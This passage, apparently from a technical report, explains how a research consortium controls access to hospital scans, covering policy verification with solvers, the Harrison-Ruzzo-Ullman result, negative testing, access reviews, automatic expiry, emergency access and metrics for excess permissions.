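| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Details of a permission that travel along a chain of programs | Limiting what helpers receive |
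| AuthZEN | A common way to query a policy decision point | Checking each request against the consortium's rules |

Booth and colleagues also consider NGAC, the graph-based standard, suitable for agents because it supports delegation and can update policies in response to events.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses OAuth to authorise access. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that MCP does not standardise checks on the purpose of each action or the source of its inputs, so the consortium has to write those rules itself.

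Agents from other organisations are a larger gap. The NCCoE's first effort would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run systems to future work. For now, the consortium registers every agent itself. University A can vouch for the student but not for an agent it runs on its own computers, so that agent can use only public data in the open tier.

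## Checking the rules and keeping access up to date

An access rule can fail because it contains a mistake or because it relies on an outdated list of people. Staff can check the rule for mistakes before it takes effect, but the list needs updating for as long as the project lasts.

### What no check can prove

Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether O'Hara has any way to get at file X. This is hard to answer because some permissions let people change other permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

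Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed list of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a series of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or a resource. For example, a command might let a file's owner enter "read" in a colleague's cell for that file.

A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not already contain it. A system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Owners often share files deliberately, so a leak is not always a problem. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted people from the matrix before checking whether the system is safe. For the hospital scans, that means leaving out University B's approvers and checking whether anyone else could add a reader.

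The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol written there. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order, and a command creates a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. The matrix leaks one specific right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can determine for every access matrix whether a right can leak.

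In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected errors in two of the original paper's other arguments, but the main result stands. They also questioned the definition of a leak, which includes deleting a right and then restoring it. They preferred to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it at the start.

#### Restrictions that make the question answerable

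The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects to serve as tape. If nobody can create subjects or resources, the number of possible matrices is finite. A program could in principle check them all, but there are too many for this to help much in practice. The consortium's matrix of users and project folders has 600,000 cells, so even a single right could be arranged in 2^600,000 ways, a number with about 180,000 digits. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

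The problem is much easier if commands can only add rights. A program can then keep applying commands until there is nothing left to add, which takes at most 600,000 additions for one right. Real systems also delete rights, but the commands in this model never require a right to be absent, so ignoring deletions can overstate what people could obtain but not understate it. If the program finds that a right cannot reach a new cell, then it cannot do so in the real system either, under Tripunitara and Li's preferred definition.

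Other restrictions work too. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a particular system in 1976 in which the time needed to settle the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) lists RBAC-PAT, a tool for role-based systems that several administrators can change at any time.

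The consortium keeps the question simple by limiting who can change access to the scans. A PI can propose a reader, but only University B's approvers can add one, and only University B can appoint approvers. Staff can therefore inspect the few commands that change the lists of readers and approvers, instead of checking every state the system could reach.

### Searching for a counterexample

If the policy language is simple enough, a program can determine exactly which requests a rule permits, assuming the rules don't change.

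Suppose the consortium wants a rule for the people who look after the scans as well as those who study them. In plain language, it says that a project member or a maintainer may read the scans if that person's training is current. Let M mean that the person is a member of an approved project, N that the person is a maintainer, and T that the training is current. The author types "M or N and T". Cedar, like most programming languages, applies "and" before "or", so the rule means

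M ∨ (N ∧ T).

To check it, the author also states a requirement, that nobody reads the scans without current training. An analysis tool translates the rule and the requirement into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here the solver looks for a request that the rule permits and the requirement forbids:

(M ∨ (N ∧ T)) ∧ ¬T.

The solver finds a request that breaks the requirement, with M true and T false. The tool turns this into a counterexample, such as a member of project 17 whose training is 376 days old. The policy writer adds brackets to make the rule (M ∨ N) ∧ T and runs the check again. A violation would now require T to be both true and false, which is impossible, so no request can break the requirement.

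Three yes-or-no facts have only eight combinations, so a careful person could check them by hand. The faulty rule permits five of these combinations, and the corrected rule permits three. But a quick test might miss the mistake, because the faulty rule correctly refuses a maintainer with lapsed training. Solvers are more useful when rules contain numbers, dates and sets, which have far too many values to try one at a time.

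The same method can compare an old policy with a new one. The solver looks for a request that one policy permits and the other refuses, and if there is none, the policies are equivalent, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service whose original policy let people see their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer split the policy into three simpler rules, one of which blocked access to private photos. The comparison showed that the new policy was less permissive, because owners could no longer open their own private photos. AWS is promoting its own tool, and the example doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

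Cedar can support this analysis because it leaves out features, such as general loops, that would make some questions unanswerable. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar*, a paper on the language's design, that translating and solving a question took an average of 75.1 milliseconds for their example policies. That is fast enough for the consortium to run the check every time someone edits a rule.

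#### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A solver can only check a rule against the requirement it is given. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band download an unreleased album. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the problem because the system does not record which band each user belongs to. The consortium would make the same mistake if it recorded that someone was a researcher but not on which project.

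AutoCedar uses a language model to write Cedar policies from plain-language requirements. Before AutoCedar writes a policy, a person or another model approves small statements of what each requirement means. AutoCedar combines the approved statements into limits on what the policy must and must not allow, and a solver checks the policy against them.

The result was equivalent to a separately prepared reference policy in 178 of 200 test cases (89%). When the same model wrote the policies directly, 132 were equivalent (66%). Checking helped, but 22 policies still differed from the reference, probably because the approved statements also differed from it. The consortium could use such a tool to draft rules, but University B would still have to read the statements about its scans.

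A proof also applies only to the policy that the tool checked. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) notes that current tools need a fully specified policy and that extending it requires more checking. The consortium therefore repeats all its checks after every change.

### Requests that the system must refuse

Tests cover what a proof leaves out, including the software that enforces access decisions. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017) distinguishes leakage, where someone gains access they should not have, from blocking, where the system refuses a legitimate request. Users who are blocked usually report it, so testers should concentrate on requests that the system must refuse.

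The consortium starts with a valid request, in which the doctoral student reads the scans for project 17 from a restricted workspace. Each test changes one fact about this request.

| Change to the valid request | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | Permit |
| Her training is 364 days old | Permit |
| Her training is 365 days old | Refuse |
| Her training date is tomorrow | Refuse |
| She has no employer on record | Refuse |
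| The company is her second employer | Refuse |
| Her session is in the open tier | Refuse |
| Her session names a project that University B has not approved | Refuse |
| She meets every condition but no longer has the researcher role | Refuse |
| Her account is on the suspension register | Refuse |
| The suspension register does not respond | Refuse |

Changing one fact about a user at a time shows which condition caused a refusal. If a test changed both the user's employer and tier, the system could fail to check one of them and still correctly refuse access.

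Some faults appear only with particular combinations of facts, and a large policy has too many to test them all. Fifty yes-or-no facts have 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. Hu and colleagues reduce the number of tests by looking at how many facts each part of a rule uses. If a rule grants access only through combinations of up to three facts, testers can cover every combination of values for any three facts, and each test covers many of these at once. In their example with five facts, 14 tests cover all 78 three-fact combinations that should lead to a refusal. The number of tests grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of facts, but rapidly with the size of the combinations.

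Mutation testing checks whether the requirements are thorough enough. A program makes a deliberate mistake in a copy of the policy, such as changing a permit to a deny, and staff check whether any requirement fails. In an example about university grades, the testers caught one of two such mistakes with three requirements. They caught both after adding a fourth, that students could receive their grades for outside work. If the consortium deleted the training condition and every requirement still held, it would know that a requirement was missing.

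NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool* combines several of these methods. Users write a policy from templates, check its properties and generate tests. The tool can also produce the policy in XACML.

The consortium enforces many decisions through Unix groups and mounted folders, so these need testing as well as the decision point. Every night, a test account tries the forbidden requests on the real machines. It uses a dummy dataset with the same access rules as the scans, so a failed test does not expose patient data. Any request that succeeds sends an alert to staff.

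### Access through a project's life

These checks can confirm that only members of project 17 can read the scans, but not that the member list is correct. The list's accuracy depends on people recording changes as they happen.

#### Request and approval

The PI requests access for a named person, states the task and proposes an end date. For a student who will spend six months training a model on the scans, that date is six months away, even if the project lasts three years. University B approves or refuses the request, and the system stores the university's reason. Later reviewers need a record of the task to judge whether the student still needs access.

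#### Change of duties

People tend to accumulate permissions when their work changes, because they need new access to start the next task but can keep the old access without interrupting any work. Suppose the student finishes training the model in June and spends the rest of the year writing a paper, for which she needs the results but no longer the scans. The consortium's form for requesting a new role therefore lists the person's existing roles and requires the PI to keep or end each one.

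#### Periodic review

In an access review, someone who knows the work checks whether each person still needs their permissions. The consortium reviews the restricted tier every six months and the other tiers once a year. With 150 restricted, 450 controlled and 2,400 open memberships, that makes 3,150 decisions a year. At one minute each, they take about 53 hours in total, or roughly ten minutes per PI. Reviewing every membership every three months would take 200 hours a year.

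A PI who receives a list with every box already ticked can approve it without reading it, so the consortium leaves the boxes empty for restricted projects and shows when each person last used the scans. University B separately reviews the full list of people who can read the scans, since a PI sees only one project and may not know about maintainers or administrators.

#### Departure

Someone who leaves a project but stays at the university may keep their access to it, because the personnel office has no departure to report. *Towards Collaboration-Aware Resource Sharing in Research Computing Infrastructures* (Nath, Soneji and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a constructed scenario. The researchers based it on how a university system with nearly 1,000 active users worked, which they had explored through ordinary accounts.

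In the scenario, a researcher, Drew, joins a project temporarily. An administrator adds him to the project's group, which gives him access to all its shared files, including some he does not need. Two colleagues also give him individual access to a set of results and to some private computing machines. When Drew leaves, removing him from the group ends only the group's permissions. His colleagues have to remember the other two permissions and remove them separately, with an administrator's help for the machines. They also have to avoid disrupting another project that he still works on with one of them.

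Nath and Soneji's team propose recording every act of sharing as part of a project, so that the permission ends when the person leaves or the project closes. Their test of a prototype in a simulated system shows that the idea can work, but not whether researchers would use it. The consortium gets part of this benefit by giving each person a separate account for each project. Closing Drew's account for one project would end all the access attached to it without affecting his access to the other project. The consortium must never reuse the closed account's number, because Unix file permissions refer to accounts by number and a new user with that number could inherit Drew's access.

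### What researchers and administrators reported

The best evidence on how people manage access to research computers comes from *It's almost like Frankenstein* (Nath et al., 2025), which interviewed 14 researchers, six of them principal investigators, and ten administrators. The interviews took place between August 2023 and June 2024 and lasted 52 minutes on average.

#### Sponsorship and coarse permissions

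Students generally needed a PI to sponsor their accounts. One administrator called this a "root of trust", since the system relied on the PI to know who belonged there. But everyone got the same kind of account, whether they were an undergraduate who had joined for one semester or a professor who had been there for years.

Seven of the ten administrators described grouping users by principal investigator, usually with one Unix group per investigator. This is easy to manage but gives people access to colleagues' unrelated work. Five researchers said that many systems gave broad access to data by default. One needed a single folder from each simulation but could also open the other 63, and worried about deleting everything by mistake. The same researcher's team had copied files into a separate folder for a temporary collaborator, then discovered that he could open their other folders too, and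 had not found a way to prevent this.

#### Trust and late removal

Twelve of the 14 researchers said their teams managed access through trust and mutual understanding rather than formal policies. Some expected this to become difficult as teams grew. One pointed out that work could already stall when it depended on a single person to grant access.

People were usually removed only after they graduated or stopped needing access, and sometimes later. One researcher said the PI sometimes forgot to remove them. Another said that former members could keep using resources until the university closed their email accounts. The administrators saw the same problem, and one said it was easy to remember to add people but "really hard" to get anyone to remember to remove them.

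#### Patched-together systems

The study's title comes from an administrator's description of a system that had grown piece by piece. File permissions, the job scheduler and the login software each controlled access in their own way, and staff connected them with workarounds. Only long-serving colleagues knew some of what was needed to run these systems. Some job policies existed only as program code, which made it hard for a new administrator to tell whether an odd permission was deliberate.

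Removing access when someone leaves is unreliable partly because it can require changes in several systems. If the person who understands one of those systems is away, some access is likely to remain.

#### The limits of the sample

The study has other limits besides its small sample. Participants described their own habits from memory, and the team recruited some of them through professional contacts or other participants. Only three of the 12 institutions supplied both a researcher and an administrator, too few to compare the two sides' accounts of the same system. All but one of the administrators worked in the United States. The study also found that only five of the 14 researchers were negative about their systems overall.

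The finding about late removals is more convincing than most of the others because researchers and administrators described them independently. The figure of 12 out of 14 is harder to generalise because teams that handle patient records may be more formal. One participant said that data about people needed stricter control.

#### Who should change the permissions

Administrators wanted to leave access decisions to PIs, partly because PIs know who has joined a project and what each person does, and partly because staff could not follow the work of every group. But PIs often had to request a change and wait for an administrator to make it. Administrators were reluctant to let PIs make changes themselves because many PIs rarely used the systems and might misconfigure them.

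The administrators' concern is reasonable if delegation means letting PIs edit Unix permissions or scheduler settings. It is less convincing for decisions that need no technical knowledge, such as confirming that someone has left. A system can let PIs make these decisions without giving them access to those settings.

### Portals, expiry and emergency access

#### Self-service portals

A self-service portal lets a PI add and remove people through a web page, and software makes the technical changes. Three administrators told Nath and colleagues that their institutions had built their own portals, but there was no common standard. ColdFront, an open-source tool, lets PIs create projects, request resources and carry out periodic reviews. Nath and colleagues think such tools still need finer access controls.

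The consortium's portal offers only the roles in its templates, so a PI cannot accidentally open a folder to everyone. She can still choose the wrong person from a list of 2,000 users, so the portal shows the person's institution and current projects before she confirms. Removals take effect at once, but University B must still approve additions to restricted projects.

The main benefit for researchers is a shorter wait. One interview participant said that support staff sometimes did not reply for weeks. However, PIs take on work that administrators used to do, and the project may stall if the PI is travelling. A PI can therefore name a deputy, such as a postdoctoral researcher, who can propose and remove members but cannot appoint another deputy. The portal also becomes a valuable target, since anyone who controls it can change the membership of every project. Keeping it separate from the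 program that makes the changes, as the Austrian cluster does, reduces that risk.

#### Automatic expiry

Automatic expiry ends access on a set date unless someone renews it, so access no longer stays open indefinitely when a PI forgets to remove it. The period is hard to choose. The table is based on the assumptions that PIs miss 5% of the renewals that people in the restricted tier still need, and that nobody reports departures.

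| Access lasts | Renewals a year | People wrongly cut off a year | Average access left after a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 600 | 30 | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 300 | 15 | 3 months |
| 12 months | 150 | 7 or 8 | 6 months |

A six-month access period fits the consortium's review schedule, so the review also serves as the renewal. If researchers lose two days of work to each wrongful interruption, they lose 30 days a year in total. Reminders to both the PI and the researcher should reduce this loss. Since the consortium cancels jobs in a restricted project when access ends, the scheduler also blocks any job that would run past the expiry date. The student then learns of the problem before her 48-hour run starts, instead of having it cancelled after 47 hours.

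Even when access expires every six months, someone whose departure goes unreported keeps unnecessary access for three months on average. Expiry therefore catches removals that were missed, but it cannot replace removing access promptly.

#### Emergency access

Strict rules sometimes block a request that cannot wait. Emergency access lets someone bypass a particular condition for a short time, with a review afterwards. Administrators have their sealed account for urgent repairs, but researchers may need a narrower exception.

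Suppose University A's training database fails on a Friday and its records become too old to satisfy the dataset rule. A team on a restricted project has just found that its model may be giving a hospital wrong results, and it needs the scans to investigate. An on-call person at University B can accept older training records for named members of the project for 24 hours. The member gives a written reason, the system alerts University B's other approvers, and one of them reviews the decision on the next working day.

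Emergency access cannot be used to override a suspension, open the scans from a lower tier, skip an export review or add someone who lacks the researcher role. These limits exist because punishing someone for a leak after a later review would not undo it.

A researcher who uses emergency access has to explain the emergency to someone who may disagree, and her colleagues will see that she used it. This discourages casual use, but it could also discourage someone with a real emergency. A paper deadline does not qualify as an emergency, though many researchers would probably say it should. If the consortium receives several emergency requests a month for the same reason, it should change the ordinary rule, because staff who routinely approve exceptions may stop examining them.

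### Measuring excess access

There is little evidence on how many unnecessary permissions people have on research systems. The interviews give examples, such as the researcher who needed one folder in 64, but no overall rate. Microsoft describes its over-broad storage token and the Kubernetes developers describe finding excessive defaults, but both are reporting on their own products, and neither gives a rate for ordinary users. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey by OWASP, a software-security organisation, that found access-control failures in every application tested, but those failures include many kinds of mistake besides granting too much access. The consortium therefore needs to measure how many unnecessary permissions people have on its own system.

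#### Permissions unused for 90 days

Let G be the set of pairs (u, p) in which user u has held permission p for at least 90 days, and let V be the pairs in G that users exercised during those 90 days. The unused share is

(|G| − |V|) / |G|.

Project 17 has 48 such pairs. In one period, seven researchers request no exports and three never read the scans. The PI leaves five of her eight permissions unused, and the administrator changes no quotas. In total, 16 of the 48 permissions, or a third, go unused.

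An unused permission may still be necessary. The PI needs to be able to cancel a faulty job even if none has gone wrong this quarter, and a researcher may export results only once, at the end of a project. The access of the three people who never read the scans deserves more attention, because they may be able to do their work without patient data. The measure can also understate excess access, because a researcher who opens the collection once counts as using it, even if she needs only a few of the scans.

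#### Time from departure to removal

The reviewer counts the days from each person's departure from a project to the date the system removed their role, then takes the median across everyone who left. Suppose nine people leave restricted projects in three months. Eight lose access after 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 30 days, and the ninth still has it after 60 days. The median is two days.

The reviewer must include the ninth person. Leaving her out would lower the median to 1.5 days and hide the worst case, which is why the consortium also reports the longest delay. The departure date should come from the PI or the personnel office. If staff instead entered the date they removed the role, every delay would appear to be zero. The measure excludes the time that sessions and jobs can continue after the role is removed.

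#### People able to export restricted data

This count covers people, not accounts, and should include every route out of the system. Up to 150 people in the restricted tier can request an export, but they need a reviewer's approval. The greater worry is the 11 people in the consortium who could take the scans out without a review. They are six administrators who can obtain root access to the storage server, four maintainers at University B and two people who run the export service, with one person holding two of these jobs.

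University B expected eight people to have the permission. Two of the administrators have moved to other work, and removing their permission reduces the number from eleven to nine. The ninth is a maintainer whom University B forgot to count.

#### Wrongly refused requests

A system that refused everyone would score well on all three of these measures, so reviewers also need to know how often it refuses people who should have access. Suppose the system refuses 60 of the 2,000 requests made to the restricted tier in a month. Staff review the refusals and find that 15 were mistakes, mostly because of late training records.

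A quarter of the refusals were therefore wrong, which is a good reason to fix the records. But if all 1,940 permitted requests were legitimate, the mistakes affected only 15 of 1,955 legitimate requests, or about 0.8%. The consortium reports both figures because either alone could mislead readers. It also counts how many people waited more than a day, because one refusal before a deadline can matter more than ten that staff correct within minutes.

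The log does not include researchers who never ask for access because they expect a refusal. Some may give up on the work, and others may borrow a colleague's login, as happened in the UK Biobank case. The consortium therefore asks a sample of members twice a year whether access rules have stopped them from doing approved work, and what they did instead. It does not use the answers to discipline anyone for sharing an account, because that would give people a reason to lie.
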